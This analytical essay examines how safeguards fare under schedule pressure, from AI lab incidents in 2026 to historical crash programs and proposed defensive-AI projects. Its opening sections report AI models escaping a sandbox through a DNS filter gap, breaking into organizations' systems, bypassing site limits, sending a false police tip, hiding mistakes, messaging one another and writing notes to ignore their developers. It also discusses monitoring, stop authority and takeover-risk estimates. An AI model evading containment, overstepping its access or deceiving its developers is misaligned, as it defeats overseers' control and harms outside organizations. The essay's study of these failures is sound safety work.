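The new rule soon failed. On September 20 an experimental model was practicing research questions with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to ask an outside chatbot for help.

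TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody halted the run by hand until about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the stop came about two hours late.

OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The assumption about internet access was wrong. The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect an escape, which it did, but neither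 assumption covered whether anyone would stop the run promptly.

The pause lasted until October 1, or 11 days by the count in Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI abandoned the run that had escaped and planned to retrain that model from the start.

OpenAI's later changes address both the delay and the gap. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers models from training to release. The company now trains its leading models without live internet access and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job should stop automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central system can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. But in September the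 order itself took two and a half hours, so the 35-second figure is less reassuring than it sounds. The automatic stop therefore matters more, though it has to work better than the previous one did.

Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have borrowed the term "safety case" from engineers without its rigor. OpenAI partly concedes this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause. The company said that structured safety documents should be required before any leading training run continues, but called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". A weak safety case still has some use. Because the assumptions were written down, OpenAI could say exactly which one had failed.

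### Slow detection at both companies

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The models were running without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes their internet access to another company's misconfigured test environment. Anthropic might not have found these cases for a long time if OpenAI had not disclosed its own, worse accident.

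In August, after OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. About two weeks later, Anthropic reported that it had paused some training. Starting in April, it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work (Fortune, 2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

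More cases followed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
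- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic said these incidents had minimal impact and were much less serious than the break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company nevertheless cut live web access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times and Fortune.

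OpenAI's older cases took even longer to become public. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, looked for leaked passwords for online services, and left messages for one another in a shared software repository. In its own notes, one model wrote instructions to ignore its developers.

| Incident | When it happened | What followed | Delay |
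|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads task data to a public website | October 2025 | OpenAI disclosed it in September 2026 | about 11 months |
| Claude models break into organizations' systems | from April 2026 | Anthropic found the cases in July | about 3 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI agent bypasses limits on an Australian Medicare statistics site | June 2026 | Australian authorities heard in September | about 3 months |
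| Claude sends a false tip to the police | July 2026 | Anthropic detected and reported it | about 2 months |
| OpenAI model contacts an outside chatbot | September 20, 2026 | Monitoring raised an alert | within 15 minutes |

Some of the delays were in detecting incidents and others in disclosing them, since a company can know about an incident long before it tells anyone. Still, the only detection that took minutes came after OpenAI had built its new monitoring system. OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days of classifying them, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organizations, which are often the ones outsiders most need to hear about, will take longer.

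People disagree about how much haste was to blame for these incidents. Many security experts told reporters that basic precautions would have prevented many of them. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed a combination of missing controls and models that had improved faster than expected. These explanations are compatible. Anthropic had 150 engineers who could do security work, but they had been building products until April.

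### Who could stop the work

OpenAI's leaders formally hold stop authority. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, and the leadership can accept or reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions and, since 2024, has been able to delay a release. The August rule gave some of this authority to the staff on call, who then had more of it than the Manhattan Project's safety engineers ever did. But the research team was also paged, so some of the people deciding whether to stop a run may have been responsible for finishing it. Staff who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership, but no further up.

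Under the policy Anthropic had in force in 2025, its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions about safeguards. The government has intervened at least once. Anthropic disabled a new model after a White House security directive, according to a report carried by PBS. President Donald Trump has shown little interest in making such intervention routine. Asked about AI in September, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

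So the companies mostly stopped themselves, and did so after a model had escaped. OpenAI expects to have to pause again. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he was considering a pause coordinated with rivals, which would remove much of the competitive disadvantage. But according to TechSpot, public calls by the heads of both companies to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a later proposal, under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before its models passed agreed levels of ability. OpenAI did not specify where the levels would lie or what would count as passing.

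### Apollo, Challenger and AI testing

The essay on Apollo dates from the spring of 2026, before any of these pauses. It praises Apollo for stopping to fix its problems, and argues that AI companies are instead repeating the normalization of deviance that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

The essay's picture of Apollo is too flattering, as the flight record shows, and its claims about AI vary in accuracy. The essay is right that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth AI Safety Level, a set of safeguards for more dangerous models, before training models that needed the third. It is also right that Claude Opus 4 reached the third level in May 2025 before Anthropic had fully defined the fourth. By April 2026, Anthropic had published some of the abilities that would trigger the fourth level, though not the full safeguards, so the essay goes too far in calling that level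 "undefined" at that point. The claim that outside testers get "days, not months" fits Opus 4.6 and some of OpenAI's 2025 models, but METR had four weeks with GPT-5.

The comparison with the shuttle's seals is weaker. Shuttle engineers had measured damage on several flights, and managers discussed it and decided to keep flying. Anthropic disclosed one conflict of interest, with no known harm. The incidents of 2026 look closer to a pattern, but several of them were failures of monitoring, in which nobody could have grown used to the problem because nobody had noticed it.

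Apollo 1 is a better parallel to the Hugging Face attack, because in both cases people relaxed their precautions for a test they thought was safe. NASA had not classed the fatal rehearsal as hazardous, since the rocket held no fuel. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and the attack came out of an evaluation that was supposed to be sealed off.

The essay also proposes giving outside testers at least 60 business days (about 12 weeks), three times the 20 that it says the European code recommends. If new models keep appearing every few weeks, testers would still be examining one when its successor was ready, so a company would have to slow its releases, which is partly the aim, or let testers examine several models at once. A simpler version would reserve the full period for models much more capable than the last one tested.

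### The rush to repair PHP

AI also puts people who do not build it under time pressure. Models have become good at finding flaws in software, so those responsible for the software have to fix the flaws before attackers find them too. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can get ahead because the strongest tools are not yet widely available. OpenAI sells those tools, so it has an interest in saying this, but the events of October 2026 fit the description.

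PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026), security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in it. Researchers normally report a flaw privately, and the maintainers publish it only when a repair is ready. Attackers can still get a clue from the repair by comparing the old code with the new, and AI speeds up that comparison too.

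This time word of the flaw leaked before a fix was out. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit it before then, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) recounts. PHP's maintainers released the emergency fixes on October 21. By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks, according to SC Media UK.

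The decoys prove that the danger was real, but it is harder to say how much the shutdowns helped. Attackers may have needed longer than people feared, or quick repairs may have left them few targets.

A website's owner had to choose between installing the repair at once and testing it first. Suppose a day of testing cuts the chance that a bad repair takes the site down from 2 percent to 1 percent, and that such an outage lasts one day. A break-in would cost 30 days of work. Waiting a day is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in that day is below

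(0.02 − 0.01) × 1 / 30 = 0.00033, or about 1 in 3,000.

These invented numbers show why the leak mattered so much. While a flaw is secret, the daily chance of an attack may well be that low, which leaves time to test a repair. Once attackers know where to look, the chance is probably higher. Limiting access gave owners a third choice, because a site that attackers cannot reach can wait for a tested repair. Owners who did this were certain to lose service, but only for a short time.

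But if a system must not fail, and a bad repair would do as much damage as a break-in, the same day of testing is worthwhile until the daily chance of attack reaches 1 percent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once. If it had started with a small group, it would have found the fault with far less damage. Starting this way would delay most security updates by only a few hours.

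### The outages of November 2026

Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), the Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused any of them. Many people suspected AI, but Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

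Evidence links only one of the outages to hurried patching. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the race to repair flaws that AI had found. He was in a position to know, but outsiders cannot check his account because the agency is secret. In the other cases, the official denials of a cyberattack or a link between the outages do not rule out botched repairs. Large computer systems also fail for ordinary reasons, and several failures in one week can be a coincidence.

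## Which safeguards survived acceleration and which were cut

The table below compares nine efforts that governments sped up. It leaves out the AI companies, because their deadlines came mostly from competitors and their record is still short. "Soviet rockets" covers the R-16 missile and Soyuz 1, and "US missiles" covers the silos and the later homeland missile defense.

The marks describe each program during its rush, before any reforms that followed an accident. A safeguard counts as kept if it worked at close to full strength, as weakened if it existed but was bypassed, overruled or understaffed, and as cut if it was missing, even if it had never existed. Each mark is a judgment based mainly on the example beside it.

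| Safeguard | Manhattan Project | Mayak | Soviet rockets | US missiles | Apollo | Polio 1955 | Swine flu 1976 | Covid-19 | Biodefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine injury prevention | Kept: safety engineers at large sites | Unknown | Cut: crowd around a fueled missile | Weakened: welding in a fueled silo | Weakened: flammable cabin | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Weakened: untrained researcher infected |
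| Design margin | Kept: spare reactor channels | Cut: no spare uranium | Weakened: one valve left on the R-16 | Weakened: elevator not designed for lowering | Weakened: no lunar module on Apollo 8 | Weakened: false margin in treatment time | Unknown | Kept: six candidates | Unknown |
| Staged testing | Weakened: huge jump in reactor power | Unknown | Cut: crew flew after failed tests | Cut: interceptors fielded before a hit | Weakened: crew on third Saturn V | Weakened: product changed after trial | Kept: trial of 3,000 people | Kept: stages overlapped | Kept: smallpox vaccination in stages |
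| Independent oversight with stop authority | Cut: outside inspectors turned away | Cut: police chief in charge | Cut: commander led the R-16 test | Weakened: critics could only advise | Weakened: Congress not told of problems | Weakened: warning stopped at one official | Weakened: insurers' stake removed | Kept: FDA and monitoring boards | Weakened: CDC regulated labs and ran its own |
| Emergency preparation | Weakened: trucks ready, residents unwarned | Unknown | Cut: no procedure for draining | Weakened: blast doors, but one ladder | Cut: no rescue team at the fatal test | Kept: recall within an hour | Weakened: no plan for stopping | Kept: stopping rules set in advance | Weakened: power failed at a new lab |
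| Manufacturing control | Unknown | Weakened: fuel corroded and jammed | Weakened: 101 faults before Soyuz 1 | Weakened: faulty kill vehicles | Weakened: unfinished hardware shipped | Weakened: failed lots unreported | Kept: wrong vaccine discarded | Weakened: contamination, caught before use | Weakened: live anthrax sent as dead |
| Consent and disclosure | Cut: patients and neighbors not told | Cut: villagers not warned | Cut: R-16 deaths hidden | Kept: interceptor misses made public | Weakened: critical review withheld | Weakened: advisers not told of test results | Unknown | Kept: trial data published | Weakened: infection hidden for a year |
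| Protection from delayed harm | Weakened: limits for workers, iodine for neighbors | Cut: dose limits ignored | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Weakened: placebo groups lost | Unknown |
| Monitoring after release | Weakened: workers watched more than neighbors | Weakened: river surveyed late | Unknown | Kept: tests after fielding | Kept: thousands of flight measurements | Kept: national surveillance | Kept: rare illness found | Kept: rare clots found | Weakened: exposures unreported |

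Monitoring after release survived in five of the nine programs, more than any other safeguard. It mostly starts after the deadline, so it rarely delays the program. Independent oversight with the power to stop work survived only in the Covid-19 program. No program is known to have fully protected people from delayed harm, and in six the evidence is too thin to judge. Manufacturing control usually weakened gradually, because a factory cannot easily stop checking its products altogether, but its checks can fall behind its output.

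### Safeguards that also protect the schedule

Leaders are more willing to fund a safeguard if it keeps the work moving. Hanford's spare channels protected the plutonium supply, and backing six vaccines made it more likely that at least one would be ready. At Mayak, engineers coated equipment with silver and gold to stop corrosion, while workers went without respirators.

Yet programs also dropped safeguards that would have saved them time. The Apollo 1 fire delayed the first crewed flight by about 20 months, far longer than it would have taken to remove flammable material from the cabin. With more testing, the missile defense program would not have had to repair interceptors it had already built. So whether a safeguard survives depends partly on whether leaders can see beforehand that it will save time.

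The Covid-19 trials are a different kind of counterexample. Companies and regulators accepted safety pauses that delayed them by weeks. The pauses may still have served the program's larger goal by protecting public trust.

### Harm that is quick and visible

The Manhattan Project took better care of workers who might fall from a scaffold than of neighbors who might develop cancer. The cleanup of the World Trade Center after September 11, 2001, outside these nine programs, followed the same pattern. Crews worked around the clock. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA (2002), counted 57 injuries that cost a workday in nearly 3.7 million hours, and no deaths. The usual measure is injuries per 200,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people:

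57 × 200,000 / 3,700,000 = 3.1.

The rate for specialty construction, which includes demolition, was 4.3. After crews had worked nearly 3 million hours, the agency reported 35 injuries and a rate of 2.3, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Says Injury Rate at WTC Half that of Similar Sites*. It therefore recorded 22 more injuries over the last 700,000 hours or so, a rate of about 6.3. Late reports may account for some of the increase. The final record was still good, but the injury rate was more than half the industry's.

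OSHA also said that illness rates at the site were far below average when the work ended in May 2002, but those rates could include only illnesses that had already appeared. A later report described widespread and lasting illness among responders and cleanup workers. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the report said many officials had ignored or played down the danger because they were so eager to show that life was returning to normal.

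Visibility also affects regulators, partly because nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevents. Cohen and colleagues point out that a drug's approval is visible immediately, but its harms may take years to emerge.

The R-16 explosion and the Apollo fire do not fit this explanation well, since both killed people within minutes. But the danger was easy to overlook beforehand. Builders see falls often enough to fear them, whereas NASA had used pure oxygen on the launch pad before every crewed flight without a fire. Safeguards seem to last when the harm is frequent as well as quick.

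### When money can replace time

Operation Warp Speed paid for factories before the vaccine trials ended, which saved months without removing a test. Money could not solve Mayak's uranium shortage, because the uranium had not been mined. Emergent's vaccine plant had funding but still lacked enough trained staff. In biodefense, funding expanded laboratories faster than anyone could oversee them.

Mining gives a much better test of what money does. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, used three decades of world prices for 16 metals to study mines in the United States. Prices change for reasons that a single mine does not control, so this is a natural experiment. A higher price gives a mine more money for safety, but also makes every hour spent on safety instead of production more expensive. In the economists' model, the effect of price *p* on accidents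 *A* is

d*A*/d*p* = *A*q(d*q*/d*p*) + *A*T(d*T*/d*q*)(d*q*/d*p*) + *A*E(d*E*/d*p*),

where *q* is output, *T* is safety training and *E* is safety equipment. *A*q, *A*T and *A*E are the effects of each on accidents. Higher output and reduced training raise the number of accidents, while better equipment lowers it, so the theory alone cannot predict the result.

In practice, the pressure to produce outweighed concern for safety. When the price of its metal rose by 1 percent, a mine had 0.15 percent more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker and 0.13 percent more safety violations. If the effect is proportional, a 20 percent price rise would mean about 3 percent more injuries. Longer hours, newer workers and changes in reporting did not fully explain the increase.

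The economists then looked at mines whose parent company also mined other metals. When the price of another metal rose, the parent had more cash to share but no new reason to hurry production at the first mine, and that mine's injury rate fell. Money therefore does improve safety, but a crash program usually brings a reason to hurry along with the money, and in mining the hurry had the larger effect.

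### Reviewers who do not answer to the schedule

In the Covid-19 program, monitoring boards could recommend halting a trial, and the FDA insisted on two months of follow-up despite White House pressure. By contrast, Bernice Eddy's warning about polio vaccine went no further than the official responsible for licensing it.

The strongest evidence on independence comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants that had to submit pollution audits. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half the plants, the researchers changed four things:

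- They assigned auditors at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had a technical agency repeat some of the measurements without notice.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. The changes cut false reports by 80 percent, and the plants then polluted less. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors.

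The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. It also tested audits under routine conditions, not in an emergency. The state could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, so an honest report had consequences. The experts who warned about missile defense were not backed by any such power.

Independence was not always necessary or sufficient, though. The Manhattan Project's officers were responsible for both safety and the schedule, yet their construction sites were safer than comparable ones. Safety officers at Kennedy Space Center already reported to the head of the center before the Apollo fire, but nobody had recognized the danger. Independent reviewers seem most useful when somebody wants to hide or excuse a known problem.

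### People at risk who can complain

Mayak fits this explanation well. Prisoners could not refuse to build the plant, and villagers did not know that their river carried radioactive waste. In 1954, by contrast, some American health departments refused to join the polio vaccine trial as first planned, which led to a better trial.

The evidence from ordinary workplaces is encouraging but less certain. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz 2013) compared union and nonunion underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for differences such as geology and mining method. Union mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths. A national agreement let union safety committees shut dangerous parts of a mine in extreme cases.

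Union mines also reported more injuries in total. Morantz thinks this is because they recorded minor injuries more fully, since deaths and serious injuries are harder to hide. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found no safety benefit from unions, and some found more reported injuries at union mines. Poor records and frequent strikes may explain why those results differ from Morantz's. Comparing union and nonunion mines also cannot rule out the possibility that safer mines were more likely to have unions to begin with.

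People can object only to dangers they know about, and Hanford's neighbors and Apollo's astronauts did not know the dangers they faced. Even people who know the danger may keep silent, as Louis Slotin's observers did.

### Schedule pressure in ordinary work

Many companies face a deadline every three months, when investors compare their profits with analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found more injuries and illnesses in American companies that just met or barely beat the forecasts than in those that missed or comfortably beat them. The difference was about 12 percent, according to Magelssen (2017). At the companies with more injuries and illnesses, workloads had risen and managers had made unusual cuts to spending they could postpone. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the study cannot prove that pressure to meet forecasts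 caused the difference.

Very long workdays appear dangerous, but the evidence on ordinary overtime is unclear. *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours* (Matre, Skogstad and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 22 studies of accidents, injuries and near misses. In the three better studies of long days, people who worked more than 12 hours had 24 percent more incidents than those who worked eight or fewer (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 40 percent). For overtime in general, the estimate was an 8 percent increase, but the data were consistent with anything from a 25 percent decrease to a 55 percent increase. The review rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

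Formal deadlines may do more harm, though researchers dispute this. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied 337 drugs that the FDA approved after it agreed to review most applications by fixed deadlines. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most prominent kind on a drug label, were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high, but this ratio is less certain because withdrawals are rare. CTV News reported that the FDA had disputed the group's 2008 study, saying that the agency's own figures showed no statistically significant excess of withdrawals. Schick and colleagues later found errors in the group's work.

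Carpenter and colleagues suggest that acceleration does the most harm to the last stages of review, such as writing the label and planning how to manage risks. If so, a safeguard's place in the schedule matters as well as its purpose, because earlier delays leave less time for the final steps. The Apollo 1 test team, for instance, received its revised procedure only the evening before the test.

This research supports the view that pressure makes accidents more likely, but most of the effects are modest. A 12 or 24 percent increase would not explain why Mayak's workers received such enormous doses. Extreme cases probably had causes besides haste, such as scarcity, secrecy or leaders nobody could refuse.

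### Accidents after the pressure had lifted

Louis Slotin died from a criticality accident at Los Alamos nine months after Japan announced its surrender. Radiation doses at Mayak's separation plant peaked two years after the first Soviet bomb test. In Arkansas, 53 men died in a missile silo that had already been on alert for two years. CDC's anthrax accident came 13 years after the anthrax letters.

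A finished crash program can leave behind dangerous habits and equipment, such as the habit of improvising at Los Alamos and a silo in Arkansas with too few exits. A new deadline can also replace the old one, as when Soviet leaders demanded more bombs. Even an unofficial deadline can have this effect, as the December rush in drug approvals shows.

A later accident is convincing evidence for this argument only if someone can identify what the original rush left behind and how that contributed to the accident. The link to the rush is reasonably strong for Slotin's death but weak for CDC, which had more than a decade to improve its procedures.

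### Shortcuts that succeeded

Apollo 8 reached the Moon safely on the first crewed flight of its rocket, and Russia's Covid-19 vaccine apparently worked despite its early approval. These successes are weak evidence that the risks were reasonable.

Suppose an engineer before Apollo 8 thought it equally likely that the flight had a 2 percent or a 20 percent chance of killing the crew. After a safe return, the probability that the higher figure was right would be

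(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.45.

One success lowers it only from 50 to 45 percent. It is better to judge a shortcut by what its leaders knew at the time and who would have suffered from a failure. By that standard, the uncrewed first flight of the Saturn V was the easiest shortcut to defend, Apollo 8 was harder, and Russia's early approval was the hardest.

### Safeguards added only after deaths

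NASA fitted the Apollo spacecraft with a quick-opening hatch after three astronauts died, and the government tightened polio vaccine testing after Cutter Laboratories' vaccine paralyzed children. Some of these improvements could have been made earlier, as NASA's administrator admitted about the Apollo redesign.

Deaths at one site can also change behavior at others. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, by Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, studied how American coal mines responded to a disaster at another mine in the same state. In the second year after the disaster, their accident rates were 18 to 80 percent lower, depending on the measure, and their productivity was 11 percent lower. The lost output cost about 2.5 times as much as the extra safety was worth, using standard values for injuries and lives. The mines may have overreacted or responded inefficiently,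 but they could have been safer before the disaster if they had accepted lower output.

Safeguards that come too late for one program can protect the next. This may explain the Covid-19 program's record better than any of the five explanations. The program accounts for six of the 17 safeguards marked as kept, and it started with a drug regulator, a system for reporting side effects, and the experience of 1955 and 1976. Somebody has to defend removing an established safeguard, whereas people may never consider adding a missing one. But having a rule doesn't ensure that people follow it, as the unreported infection at Texas A&M showed.

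Better monitoring can also make a program look more dangerous. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, based on preliminary signs of benefit. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, typically about two years after approval. It withdrew two for safety reasons, and most of the other actions were new warnings. The FDA acted on 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. Regulators may have found more problems with those 13 because they looked harder, but they may also have expected more trouble from them to begin with. The study had no comparison group of normally approved cancer drugs, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from early approval.

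### How much nine programs can show

Nine programs are enough to disprove a claim that a safeguard always survives under a given condition, but too few to measure how much each condition matters. If each of the five explanations either applies to a program or does not, there are 32 combinations, and nine programs can cover at most nine. Several conditions also occur together, as at Mayak, so their effects are hard to separate.

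A good fit could also be luck. Suppose an explanation is worthless and fits each program with the probability of a coin toss. It would still fit at least seven of the nine 9 percent of the time. With five such explanations, the chance that at least one does so well is

1 − (1 − 0.09)⁵ = 0.38, or about 38 percent.

Even that holds only if the programs are independent, but Mayak copied Hanford, and Apollo borrowed methods from the missile programs. Hindsight can also bias the marks, because a safeguard is easier to call weak after learning that somebody died. And because investigators study accidents, the record describes failed safeguards in more detail than those that worked.

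Of the five explanations, the one for independent reviewers has the strongest support because it was tested in a randomized trial. The mine study gives good evidence that money helps, and that pressure to produce can outweigh it. The evidence that people at risk need a way to complain is suggestive. The other two explanations rest mostly on the cases themselves, and both need qualifying because leaders have to foresee that a safeguard will save time, and a visible harm has to happen often enough for people to expect it.

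## Racing to build defenses against dangerous AI

No government has yet run a crash program for defensive AI, meaning AI systems built to find, block or repair harm done by other AI systems or by people using them. Some analysts and officials want one, or something close to it. Others think racing to build powerful AI, even for defense, would create the danger it was meant to prevent.

### Three possible crash programs

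The most familiar idea is a national project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. It also recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The government might merge the leading companies' researchers, computers and methods at secure sites and try to build a system strong enough to defeat any hostile AI. It could claim this power under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry toward national defense. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) says that people disagree about how far the act reaches.

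A leading company could also act alone. Greenblatt (2025) imagines one using a lead of two to nine months over its rivals for safety work. The company would stop making its AI more capable once the AI could do useful research, set many copies to work on controlling their successors, and eventually hand most of the research over to AI. It is hard to know when to stop. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* suggests that a company with a short lead may do best to accept some risk of losing control early on, because that leaves more time to make the handover safe. A company with a large lead could pause sooner.

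The third program would begin with an attack or a warning. Suppose AI agents break into the computers of several hospitals and power companies one weekend. A software firm has a defensive AI that can repair flaws without human help, but has tested it for only three weeks. By Monday, officials want it on thousands of networks. The research institute RAND has run an exercise in which participants played senior officials responding to a similar emergency, a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on the exercise, identifies establishing who or what was behind the attack as one of the main needs, and the answer would shape the international response.

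### What the proposals would do

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, prefers Operation Warp Speed as a model. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), he cites a workshop of six forecasters and five AI policy experts, who doubted that the government could manage AI development directly when the talent was in private companies. Laye wants the government to set goals and tests, fund ambitious projects, coordinate computing power and keep out spies. The program would aim to produce an AI researcher that makes ten years of progress in one year. His list doesn't include an independent regulator like the FDA, whose insistence on two months of follow-up was one of Warp Speed's most important safeguards.

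According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND's 2026 strategy calls for spending now on safety research, tools for verifying international agreements, and crisis plans, so that the United States can decide later whether to speed up, cooperate or stop. That decision would depend partly on how close the danger is and whether rivals can cooperate on restraint. If the danger is close, the strategy favors buying time and building defenses. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the country is mostly just accelerating.

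In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) recommend a slowdown they call Plan A. In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause new training, while existing models keep running. Research then resumes in public. Developers pause again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts. They wait until 2040 to approach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work.

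Their alternatives include a national project and a leading company acting alone. Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it starting in early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports his estimates and the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan happening.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
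|---|---|---|
| Verified international slowdown (A) | 72% | 3–15% |
| National project that sabotages China and uses the extra time for safety (B) | 50% | 8–15% |
| Domestic regulation to buy time (C+) | 45% | 8–25% |
| Leading company spends its lead on safety (C) | 40% | 10–20% |
| Race at nearly full speed (D) | 25% | 25–50% |

These numbers are educated guesses, and Lifland says he is confident only that Plan A is substantially better than the plans below it. His figure for Plan A implies a 28 percent risk of takeover. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, puts the risk of total catastrophe under the same plan at roughly 15 percent. In 2025, Greenblatt, also an author, estimated a 7 percent takeover risk for a similar ten-year slowdown. These estimates differ by up to a factor of four, even though the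 people who made them largely agree about policy.

Larsen and colleagues consider racing itself the main danger. They expect the winner to have only a small lead and little willingness to slow down. Even if the winner kept control of its AI, a handful of people would have enormous power. Gibbons also wants to give the government more time to deal with the threats.

A national project might also provoke the conflict it was meant to deter. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a state on the verge of superintelligence as an emergency for its rivals, who might threaten sabotage. The article summarizes *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), which proposes that states deter one another with such threats and also limit the spread of dangerous AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* replies that mutual restraint and resilience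 would be safer than threats of attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), prioritizes avoiding strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes, without trying to win the race or slow it.

### Is there really a race?

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. In 1942 German leaders decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb, but the Allies did not know this. In November 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building a weapon. General Groves wanted more proof, and had it by April 1945, when Allied troops seized most of Germany's uranium ore.

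The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. The first test took place eight months after the discovery in Strasbourg. The war with Japan gave officials another reason to continue, but Japan was not close to building a bomb, so the original argument for taking risks to be first no longer applied.

The missile gap followed a similar course. In the late 1950s, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. In September 1961, a new estimate, based partly on satellite photographs, put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25. The United States was already ahead. It still expanded its Minuteman force to 1,000 missiles by 1967, reportedly because Defense Secretary Robert McNamara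 thought Congress would not accept fewer. The Soviet Union later built a large missile force, so Americans had been wrong more about the timing than about Soviet ambitions.

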